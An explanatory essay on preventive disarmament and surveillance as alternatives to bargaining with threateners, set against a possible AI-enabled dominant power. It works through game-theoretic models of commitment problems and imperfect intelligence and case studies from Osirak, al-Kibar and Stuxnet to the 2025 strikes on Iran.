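# Preventive disarmament and pervasive surveillance as alternatives to bargaining with threateners

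## Answering threats or removing the means to make them

Preventive disarmament means taking away an opponent's capacity to do great harm before the opponent uses it. The methods range from bombing a weapons plant to signing a treaty under which a government gives up its arsenal, and they extend to surveillance of whole populations when the danger may come from individuals. A government can instead bargain over what the other side wants or deter it by promising heavy retaliation, but these more familiar responses leave the capacity in place.

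A lead in artificial intelligence may soon make one actor much stronger than all others, though not necessarily invulnerable. Such a *dominant power* would face a choice between answering threats and removing the means to make them. A *threatener* is a weaker actor that threatens great harm unless its demands are met. It seems odd that a threatener could extract anything from a dominant power, since superior strength settled such matters for most of military history.

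### How a weak actor extorts a strong one

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's 1966 book on strategy, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force seizes, repels or disarms regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion exploits the enemy's wishes by threatening pain that the enemy can avoid by giving way. Opposing strengths can cancel out, since two armies cannot both overcome each other, but both sides can hurt each other terribly, and neither side's suffering relieves the other's.

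For centuries an army usually had to win before it could exploit this power to hurt. Besiegers, for example, could enslave a city only after breaching its walls. Nuclear weapons removed the need to win first, because a missile can reach a city while the army defending it is still intact. Schelling's example of a weapon that nearly did this is the German V-2 rocket, which could strike Britain over the heads of the Allied armies but carried no payload destructive enough to make the strikes worthwhile.

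The political scientist James Fearon applies the point to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Intense conflicts between major powers used to resemble wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill could defeat an opponent who cared more about winning. Between nuclear states, they resemble auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by accepting limited nuclear damage. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

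Strategists call bidding in risk brinkmanship. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, treats it as a probabilistic threat, in which a government deliberately gives up some control over events and tries to control how much it gives up. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a modest demand, but a threat to make one slightly more likely is easier to believe.

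Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been close to helpless against a determined major power unless another major power supported it. Fearon judges that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion without such an ally. The enormous American lead in warheads, tanks and soldiers also hasn't given the United States any noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop building weapons.

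Security from invasion is different from income by extortion, though, and North Korea's record at extortion looks poor. Hwang (2025) writes in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* that North Korea frequently uses brinkmanship and remains one of the most isolated countries in the world. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Washington and Pyongyang have both used blackmail in their standoff, and neither has specified what it would do.

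One difficulty for a threatener is being believed, since carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it. Ellsberg (1968) lists four remedies in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which he gave as a lecture in 1959. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that Hitler did the last by actually being irrational.

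### Why a deal usually beats a fight

Both sides lose something in a war, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this precise with an example of two states dividing $100. Either state can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state. Any split that gives both more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range.

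If state A wins with probability p, and war costs A and its opponent fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so costlier wars leave more room for agreement.

A weak actor's leverage comes from what Schelling called the power to hurt, as a lopsided version of the same calculation shows. If the dominant power has a 95% chance of winning and its costs are still $20, war is worth $75 to it, so it would concede up to $25 rather than fight. If the threatener then gets a weapon that raises those costs to $60, the dominant power's odds of victory stay the same, but war is now worth only $35 to it, and it would concede up to $65.

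Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, none of which he finds especially strong. The first is that some true probability of victory exists, even if the two sides disagree about it. The second is that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same expected value. The third is that the parties can divide the stakes, with side payments if necessary.

Fighting shrinks the pie, as Powell (2006) puts it, so some division of the larger pie should usually have satisfied everyone. Fearon gives two main reasons why deals still fail. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve and good reasons to bluff about both, and one side may be unable to bind itself not to exploit greater power later (the commitment problem). Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace. A dominant power that must hold off the same opponent every year, indefinitely, may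 eventually decide that fighting once would cost less.

### What paying leaves out

By a simple rule, yielding to a threat looks worthwhile when the loss from meeting the demand is smaller than the probability that the threat is carried out times the damage it would do. A 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm, for example, justifies accepting a loss of up to 20 units. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, describes a case in which Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost to herself of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. By this rule, Bob should pay if he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above 10%.

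The rule is a reasonable first approximation, but it assumes that paying eliminates the risk, when paying only reduces it. If paying would cut a 2% chance of catastrophe to 0.5%, Bob should pay at most 15 units to avoid 1,000 units of harm, rather than 20. He also has to guess the probability, and the threatener works hard to inflate his guess. All four of Ellsberg's techniques serve that purpose.

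The larger omission is that giving in encourages others to make threats of their own, so a concession can cost far more than the sum demanded. If paying 20 units attracts three more demands of the same size, and the victim meets those too, the concession costs 80 units in total.

The same threatener may also come back. Hwang models two parties who deal with each other indefinitely. In each period a proposer makes an offer that the other party can veto, and a veto leaves both with nothing for that period, which represents the disaster. The proposer does not know at first whether his opponent is weak. If she accepts a bad offer, he learns that she is and makes her worse offers from then on. She therefore holds out unless today's offer makes up for all the worse ones to come, and the proposer can seldom offer that much. Brinkmanship tends to fail, and only proposers who like risk attempt it.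 She may do better still by announcing a precondition and refusing to consider offers that fall short of it, provided the proposer is likely to meet it.

That is a respectable argument for never paying. It has two weak points.

A threatener may have a reputation to protect too. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes a hypothetical extortionist with twenty targets. He might want one of them to resist, because punishing that one keeps the other nineteen compliant. The more victims a threatener has, the less one victim's resistance will discourage him.

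The other weakness is more serious, because the case for refusing depends on there being later threats to deter. Hwang's vetoer can refuse because she loses one period and the game goes on. A government that refuses a kidnapper may likewise lose a hostage and keep its reputation for the next case, but if it refuses someone holding a pandemic agent, there may not be a next case. Accepting some failures now in return for fewer threats later has little appeal if a single failure would be intolerable.

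Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, find that when nobody can make binding promises, a dominant power can appease a potential aggressor better with a continuing stream of payments than with a lump sum. The intuition is that a threatener who attacks loses the remaining payments. But the payments never end, the threatener keeps the weapon, and Schwarz and Sonin find that a self-enforcing peace may be impossible when the parties are averse to risk. In other work on bargaining without commitment, Fearon examines the fear behind most objections to appeasement, that one small concession leads to many more or even to complete elimination. He treats whether this happens as an open question to be answered with a model, and the concessions may well stop before elimination.

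Deterrence lets the victim avoid paying. Suppose Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, so she has much less reason to threaten him. This works on a threatener who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify.

Answering threats does not work on everyone. Schelling argued that any kind of coercion requires that the two sides' interests not be completely opposed, and he observed that a threat of damage is useless against a vehicle with nobody in it. Someone who only wants mass death is not, strictly speaking, a threatener, because he demands nothing and there is nothing to offer him. But the same weapon is as useful to him as to an extortionist, and a dominant power may not know which of them has it. People who want mass death are central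 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become much stronger.

### Acting before the threat

Preventive measures aim to remove the capacity to make threats. An attack destroys weapons or the plants that make them. Sabotage disables a programme covertly, for instance with malware or faulty parts. Control of materials denies would-be builders something they cannot easily make, such as enriched uranium. In agreed disarmament, the owner gives up the weapon, usually in exchange for something and under inspection. Surveillance is used to find people trying to build or use a weapon, so that police can stop them. Attack and sabotage need no consent from the target, which makes them brute force in Schelling's sense. Agreed disarmament is still bargaining,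 but over the weapon instead of the threatener's demand.

Strategists distinguish prevention from preemption. A preemptive attack answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, as when the other side is fuelling its missiles and waiting means absorbing the first blow. A preventive attack is aimed at a danger that may arise later, such as a half-built enrichment plant. To preempt, a government has to be right about what its opponent is doing this week, whereas to prevent, it has to be right about what its opponent will be able and willing to do years from now. A government considering a preventive attack also still has time to try something else, and Fearon objects that the usual case for preventive war ignores this. A state that is growing stronger does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, and anyone who defends the war must explain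 why no such deal would hold.

### Who would disarm whom

The dominant power could be a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system, and the methods available depend on which it is. A state has armed forces, police and courts. A coalition has more of each, but its members must agree on when to use them. A company might run the most capable AI and still have no lawful power to attack or search anyone, so its main method would be controlling who uses its models.

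Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems as a party to conflict, whether a single agent, a swarm of copies or something like a corporation. He confines the analysis to systems of roughly human-level power. Bargaining models apply less well as the gap between two sides becomes extreme, because conflict does less and less harm to the stronger one, as when people step on anthills. A power that dominant would have no extortion problem. The difficult case is an actor that could win any war but still suffer terribly in one. Fearon expects even a far stronger state to remain in that position against a well-prepared nuclear opponent, because he doubts that AI will make a disarming strike reliable.

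AI may increase the number of opponents. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the most worrying effect of advanced AI on national security will probably be wider access to weapons of mass destruction, for individuals and small groups as well as for states. He puts biological and chemical weapons first, followed by radiological and perhaps nuclear ones. He writes that if people everywhere could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

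Lack of expertise has been an obstacle to making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money in the 1990s but failed with both botulinum toxin and anthrax, in large part because its members did not understand their materials. AI can supply that understanding far more easily than it can supply an enrichment plant. Fearon notes that producing and delivering an agent on an industrial scale is still hard and gives investigators more to detect. An agent that spreads by itself would largely remove this barrier.

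The yielding rule also fails when there are many threateners. Suppose fifty threateners each have an independent 2% chance of causing the same 1,000 units of harm, which can happen only once. Paying each of them 20 units matches the expected harm from that threat alone, but paying all fifty costs 1,000 units. Refusing them all leaves a 64% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of about 640 units. A measure that disarmed all fifty for 300 units would be better than either, provided that it worked and that the attempt did not set off the attack it was meant to prevent.

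## When a preventive attack pays

Disarming an opponent by force costs money and kills people immediately, while the harm it prevents is in the future and may never happen. The opponent could offer concessions instead, but the dominant power may be unable to rely on them because of the commitment problem.

### A promise nobody can enforce

A two-period model shows how this happens. A dominant power and a weaker state divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The weaker state has no weapon in the first period and will have one in the second, unless the dominant power attacks before then. The dominant power's chance of winning a war is p1 before the weaker state arms and p2 afterwards, and the winner takes the prize from then on. War reduces the dominant power's payoff by cA and the weaker state's by cB. The weight d, between 0 and 1, measures how much both sides care about the second period.

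An attack in the first period is worth p1(1 + d) − cA to the dominant power. Peace gives it at most 1 in that period, because the weaker state cannot hand over more than the whole prize. In the second period the weaker state could expect 1 − p2 − cB from fighting and will not settle for less, so the dominant power keeps at most p2 + cB. It therefore attacks when

p1(1 + d) − cA > 1 + d(p2 + cB)

Suppose that p1 is 0.95, both costs are 0.1 and d is 1, which makes an attack worth 1.8. The dominant power then attacks if the weapon would cut its chance of winning below 0.7. At 0.4, for example, peace is worth at most 1.5, so it attacks. At 0.8, peace is worth up to 1.9, so it does not.

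The war at p2 = 0.4 is wasteful. It leaves the dominant power with 1.8 and the weaker state with nothing, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 1.9 and 0.1 over the two periods. But once armed, the weaker state could get 0.5 by fighting in the second period, and nobody would believe its promise to accept 0.1.

Rearranging the inequality shows what drives it:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + cA + d × cB

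The left side is the power that the dominant power expects to lose. The right side consists of its chance of losing a war now, the cost of attacking, and the extra share it could keep later because the weaker state also wants to avoid a war. With the numbers above, the right side comes to 0.25. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. He finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks, since a side that keeps bargaining gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

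The result depends heavily on who makes the offers. In the inequality, the dominant power makes them, so it keeps everything that both sides save by avoiding war. An extortionist would make the demands himself, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, and would leave the dominant power with only what it could get by fighting, p2 − cA. Peace is then worth only 1.7 even when p2 is 0.8, and the dominant power attacks whenever the weapon would cut its chance of winning below 0.9. A dominant power that expects extortion therefore has reason to attack over a much smaller shift in power than one that expects to keep making the offers.

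Whether a preventive attack is worthwhile also depends on how long the losses from war last. In Fearon's model, states bear the loss once, while the prize yields benefits every period forever. The loss therefore matters very little to very patient states, and even a small lasting shift in power can justify an attack. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is 20%, patient states fight only over a shift of more than 25 percentage points, and if it is half, no shift is large enough. Fearon's assumption better fits a raid on a half-built plant, while Powell's better fits a war that might end with the release of a pathogen.

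In both versions the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil. A threatener who never uses his weapon can have much the same kind of leverage. Fearon adds that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than conceding, the weapon would give its owner no leverage and a preventive attack would be unnecessary. A believable policy of never giving in to threats would therefore weaken the case for prevention, but only against people who want the weapon for bargaining.

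It is harder to say how often the commitment problem causes wars. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, and a Russian promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans would have been worthless once Russia was strong enough to break it. Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim it caused the war.

Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, looks for this pattern in data on rivals with nuclear programmes and on shifts among major powers. He argues that very unequal pairs should fight over smaller shifts in power, because a war against a weak opponent brings smaller losses and a more certain outcome. In his estimates, moving from a pair as even as Egypt and Iraq to one as unequal as the United States and Iraq adds 21 percentage points to a baseline 16% risk of preventive conflict. Some of that difference may have other causes, since expected shifts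 in power do not occur at random. The result is still consistent with the inequality above, in which a higher p1 lowers the shift needed for an attack.

The commitment problem also applies to a power that is only about to become dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the problem raises the risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. In that case, the states about to fall behind have the motive to attack.

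### When the weaker side chooses whether to arm

So far we have assumed that the weapon arrives on schedule, as the gains from economic growth might. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), the target instead chooses whether to pay for a weapon that will be ready in the next period. The dominant power may or may not detect the programme, and then chooses between attacking and bargaining.

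If the dominant power can see everything, peace holds. The dominant power would attack as soon as the target began to arm, so the target does not arm. This threat is credible only if the weapon would harm the dominant power more than attacking would. If attacking would do it more harm, the target can arm openly and the dominant power tolerates it. Peace still holds, but the dominant power is open to extortion.

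Secrecy changes this. Let G be the target's gain in bargaining power from the weapon, discounted for the delay, k the cost of the programme and m the chance that the dominant power detects it. If an undetected programme never drew an attack, arming in secret would be worth its cost when

(1 − m) × G > k

If G is 0.5 and k is 0.1, for example, the target stays unarmed as long as the dominant power would detect a programme at least 80% of the time. Transparency can therefore replace attack even when intelligence is imperfect, provided detection is likely enough that the target doesn't expect to gain by cheating.

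Below that level, neither side can settle on a single course of action. If the target never armed, the dominant power would have no reason to attack after finding nothing, so the target would gain by arming. But if the target always armed, the dominant power would always attack, and arming would be pointless. In equilibrium, both sides are therefore unpredictable. The target sometimes arms, and the dominant power sometimes attacks although it has found nothing. Some of those attacks hit targets that have no programme.

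Debs and Monteiro show that, in the indefinitely repeated version of the model, paying the target to stay unarmed can fail. The payments give the dominant power a new reason to attack, because a successful attack both disarms the target and ends the payments. When detection is weak, even very patient states may be unable to sustain such a deal.

### How much suspicion is enough

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little evidence an attacker might need. Let q be the probability that the target is arming, L the loss that an armed threatener would cause, s the share of that loss that an attack would avert, and C the cost of the attack. An attack pays when

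q × s × L > C

Suppose that L is 100. An attack that averts 60% of the loss and costs 20 is worthwhile when q is above 33%. If a better attack averts 90% and costs 5, the threshold falls to 5.6%. Attacking on a 10% suspicion is then worthwhile, even though nine out of ten such targets are innocent if the suspicion is accurate.

Suppose ten of 100 targets are arming, and a detector catches 90% of real programmes but also raises a false alarm over 10% of innocent targets. It flags nine of the ten that are arming and nine of the 90 that are innocent, so only half its alarms are true. The power that loses little by attacking would have attacked all 100 targets without the detector. It now attacks only the 18 that are flagged, which reduces the number of innocent targets it attacks from 90 to nine. The detector makes the power that loses a lot by attacking more likely to attack. At 10% suspicion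 that power would have attacked nobody, but each alarm raises its suspicion to 50%, so it now attacks the same 18 targets, including the nine innocent ones.

C includes only what the attacker counts. If the attack with a C of 5 also did 45 units of harm to the people it hit, and the dominant power counted that harm, C would be 50 and the threshold would be 56%. A state that never has to answer for deaths on the other side may give them little weight. For a company, C would probably include prosecution.

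The calculation holds q fixed, but in Debs and Monteiro's model the target responds to the danger of attack. With the earlier values of G and k and a 60% chance of detection, their formulas imply that if a preventive war wastes 0.2 of the prize, the target arms 63% of the time and 27% of wars are mistaken. If the war wastes only 0.1, the target arms 38% of the time, but half of all wars are mistaken. Less wasteful attacks therefore deter arming and slightly reduce the number of wars, but they raise the overall chance that the dominant power attacks a target with no programme from 19% to 31%. An attack that keeps the target disarmed for longer has the same effect as a less wasteful one, because its losses are spread over more years.

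A lead in AI might make a power's attacks more reliable and require fewer resources, so it would attack on weaker suspicion that a target is arming. The lead might also improve its intelligence gathering, which would make secret arming less attractive. If its attacks improved but its intelligence gathering did not, innocent targets would be in more danger than before.

### Waiting for better intelligence

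A programme usually takes years, so the dominant power can also wait and watch. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. Leaders act on the shift they expect, so they may attack to prevent one that would never have come, or do nothing before one that does. President Truman knew in 1946 that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but did not attack. Other accounts stress that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral qualms about it. Bas and Coe think part of the reason was a belief that the Soviets would need a long time to build a bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

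The same paper gives an example of the opposite choice. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had recently acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes did this to keep the others from getting muskets too.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), a programme passes through an early and a late stage before it produces a weapon, and the observing state only occasionally learns of its progress. Without an agreement, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent. It attacks if it learns that the programme has reached the late stage, but it may also attack without such news, because its suspicion grows with every period in which it learns nothing.

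Suppose that each year an early-stage programme has a 20% chance of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage programme has a 30% chance of producing a weapon. An observer knows that the programme began in the early stage and has heard nothing since. Bas and Coe's formula gives a 15% chance that the programme is in the late stage after one year, and a 41% chance after five. The estimate never goes above 58%, because a programme that had been in the late stage for many years would probably have produced a weapon, and the model assumes that everyone would know. An observer who attacks once the estimate reaches 33% would do so after the fourth year without news, while one who requires 60% would never attack without other evidence.

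This can lead to mistaken wars, crises that flare up and fade, and weapons that surprise the observer. Better monitoring can make a mistaken war less likely by giving the observer a reason to wait for firmer evidence. But Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, may encourage proliferation. Waiting gives the programme more time, and by chance it may produce a weapon before the observer gets that evidence.

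*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds the option of admitting inspectors, which lets a target without a bomb avoid an attack for certain. Some governments would lose little politically by doing this, but others would lose so much that they would rather suffer an attack, and the dominant power cannot tell which kind it faces.

In this model, better intelligence makes the dominant power more cautious about attacking. When intelligence is poor, a target that badly wants a bomb often builds one. The dominant power knows this, so it always attacks when its intelligence indicates a bomb and sometimes when it doesn't. Once intelligence is good enough, the target seldom builds, so a report of a bomb is surprising and may well be wrong. The dominant power therefore hesitates even after such a report and never attacks without one. With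 perfect intelligence, the target doesn't build a bomb and the dominant power doesn't attack. The target also gains from better intelligence, enough that it might want to leak true information about itself.

In Jelnov and colleagues' numerical example, intelligence is right 80% of the time and 90% of targets are of the kind that refuses inspection. When such a target has no bomb and intelligence correctly reports none, the dominant power still attacks 37.5% of the time. It does so because targets of this kind build a bomb 82% of the time, so there is a 53% chance that one exists even when intelligence reports none. Attacks on such targets after a correct report of no bomb occur in only about 5% of all cases, and about 11% of all attacks in the example hit a target without a bomb.

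Improving poor intelligence can make the target more likely to arm before it makes arming less likely. In the example, building becomes more common as accuracy rises to about 86%, and less common only above that. The formulas of Debs and Monteiro show the same pattern. With a war that wastes 0.2 of the prize, the target arms 63% of the time when the chance of detection is 60%, 73% of the time when it is 75%, and never when it is 80%. As detection improves, the dominant power attacks less often after finding nothing, which makes a secret programme safer until detection is good enough to make it pointless. War still becomes less likely throughout, so the improvement is worth having.

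### The invasion of Iraq

The main case study for these models is the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not developing one. Debs and Monteiro use the war to explain why a powerful state might attack a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence. Iraq could not commit to staying unarmed, and the United States could not rule out a hidden programme.

Their account leaves Saddam Hussein's behaviour puzzling, since he had no weapons of mass destruction and could have shown it. Jelnov and colleagues answer that revealing the truth would have weakened him in the Arab world and at home, where many in his own ruling circle believed that he had such weapons. He also thought that it might encourage Iran and Israel to attack, and he did not believe that the invaders would reach the heart of the country. So he let United Nations inspectors in but did not fully cooperate with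 them.

His position shows that transparency cannot always replace attack, because a government cannot easily prove to one opponent that it is unarmed without proving it to all of them. Inspection is more attractive to a target that fears only the dominant power, or that can expect protection from its other enemies once it has let inspectors in.

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) instead explains the war by the costs of peace, in this case continued arming. If this is right, a clean inspection report might not have prevented the war, because the United States would still have had to pay to contain Iraq in later years. Both this explanation and the models of suspicion fit the known facts about Iraq, and one war is not enough evidence to determine how much each motive contributed.

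### Where the models break down

Transparency keeps the peace only if the target would rather stay unarmed than be attacked. Someone who wants mass death may not care about being attacked, and watching him is then useful only because it shows the police or the air force where to go. Even a government may not fear an attack. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, consider a weak state with no bomb that wants to provoke a strike to win support at home and abroad, so the threat of a strike would not deter it.

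Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. Powell describes how British leaders in the 1930s were at first unsure what would satisfy Hitler and made larger and larger concessions to find out. They became more willing to fight as they grew more confident that nothing they would concede could satisfy him.

These models also have a single target, while a dominant power worried about engineered pathogens might have to watch a thousand laboratories. Suppose one of them is building a weapon, and the dominant power has the detector and the attack with a low C from the earlier example. About 100 innocent laboratories would set off the alarm, so an alarm would be right less than 1% of the time, far below the 5.6% needed to justify an attack. The dominant power would attack none of them. But if the weapon would cause a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold would drop to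 0.006%, and attacking even the laboratories that the detector had cleared would be worthwhile. When the feared loss is large enough, the calculation no longer distinguishes guilty laboratories from innocent ones, and the decision depends almost entirely on how much of C the attacker is willing to count.

Finally, the models assume that leaders weigh evidence correctly. Jelnov and colleagues also assume that both sides know exactly how accurate the dominant power's intelligence is. Real leaders often disagree widely on such questions. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon attributes much of that disagreement to information that only Japan had, without which rational leaders could have made the same mistake. But he says he knows of no clear case in an international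 crisis where leaders lowered their estimate of winning because the other side refused to back down. A target whose leaders underrate the accuracy of the dominant power's intelligence will arm when it should not, and a dominant power that overrates that accuracy will attack on reports it should doubt.

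## What strikes on weapons programmes have achieved

The value of a preventive attack depends on how much of the danger it removes and for how long. Governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, which provides some evidence on both points. But the cases are few, and many happened during other wars.

### The parts of a programme

A nuclear programme needs buildings, weapons material, specialised equipment, people who know how to use it, and a government willing to keep paying. Air strikes are best at destroying buildings, if the attacker knows where they are and has bombs that can reach them. They also destroy much of the equipment inside, but not the workshops that made it. Weapons material is harder to destroy, because enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs fits in the back of a truck, and bombing a tunnel where it is stored may only bury it.

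An attacker can kill scientists, but a mature programme employs thousands of people, and the knowledge of those killed survives in documents and colleagues' memories. A strike could weaken the government's will to continue by persuading leaders that the attacker will destroy whatever they build, or strengthen it by persuading them that only a bomb would prevent the next strike.

How long a strike delays a bomb depends on the fastest route it leaves open. Suppose a state would need five years to replace a reactor but could build an enrichment plant in three. Destroying the reactor then delays a bomb by at most three years. If the state already has a plant that the attacker doesn't know about, the delay is much shorter, even if the strike destroys every target.

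### The record since 1942

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of attacks on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many of the attacks had modest effects. Allied aircraft bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in November 1943, which set back production for Germany's programme by a few months. An Iranian raid in 1980 caused only minor damage to Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. In 1991 American bombing badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed, and other plants escaped partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

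*Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of whether bombing affects proliferation, counts only attacks intended to delay a country's acquisition of the bomb. Iraq's repeated raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s are doubtful cases by that definition, because Iraq was bombing economic and industrial targets generally.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor, and other researchers got the same estimate when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This rules out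 errors of computation, but it doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers. Such concerns have sometimes influenced individual decisions, however. India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". But Israel, which felt more threatened, then bombed the reactor itself. A state that relies on the consequences of an attack to protect its programme is probably safest from opponents that don't feel very threatened by it.

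A rough comparison of Fuhrmann's cases also favours attack. Israel, China, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all got the bomb. Other governments considered striking each of them before or around the time it built its first one, but held back. Governments did attack the programmes of Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. The first three never got a bomb, and Iran is not known to have one.

That comparison overstates what the strikes achieved. Germany lost a world war, defeat and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Syria fell into civil war. Attackers also choose easy targets. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was about to build a weapon. The United States did not bomb China or North Korea, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Some of the difference in outcomes therefore came from conditions that existed before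 any attack.

### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Several senior American officials later said that, because of the raid, the United States did not have to face a nuclear-armed Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during that war, thanked the pilots.

Events inside Iraq suggest that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor intensified Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitored it, so Iraq would have had difficulty using it to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government began a far more determined and better-hidden effort to enrich uranium. Its staff reportedly grew from about 400 to about 7,000. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a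 bomb, but the Gulf War and the inspections imposed after Iraq's defeat stopped the programme.

It is harder to say how much of this effort the raid caused. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and had other reasons to want a bomb. But the raid removed a reactor that foreigners could watch, and they mostly couldn't see the programme that followed. If Iraq would otherwise have kept relying on Osirak, the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

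Israel's attack on Syria had a better result. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before the reactor began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have tried again. It had depended on foreign help and could not easily replace the reactor. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Israel's official silence made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. Civil war began less than four years later, and Islamic State fighters eventually held the surrounding area. The strike may have kept them from capturing a reactor, though the war would probably have disrupted the programme anyway.

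Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written. It infected the computers controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and made the machines spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted that the delay was nearly that long, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

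Sabotage had one advantage over bombing, which was that inspectors kept visiting Natanz. Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the inspectors' counts of centrifuges.

### The strikes of June 2025

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria. More than a decade before the strikes, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to curtail the programme significantly. One of them, the Fordow enrichment plant near Qom, was inside a mountain.

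Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign on 22 June with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The first American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at one to two years.

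Much of the disagreement about the delay concerns Iran's enriched uranium. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing began. By the agency's standard, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, form or location.

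By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach 90%, the level usually used in weapons. Most of the work comes in the early stages, because natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235 and a plant has to process a great deal of material to remove the rest. A state that keeps a stock of 60% uranium can therefore lose nearly all its enrichment capacity and still reach 90% in a small plant. It would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device, and the strikes may have made those steps harder.

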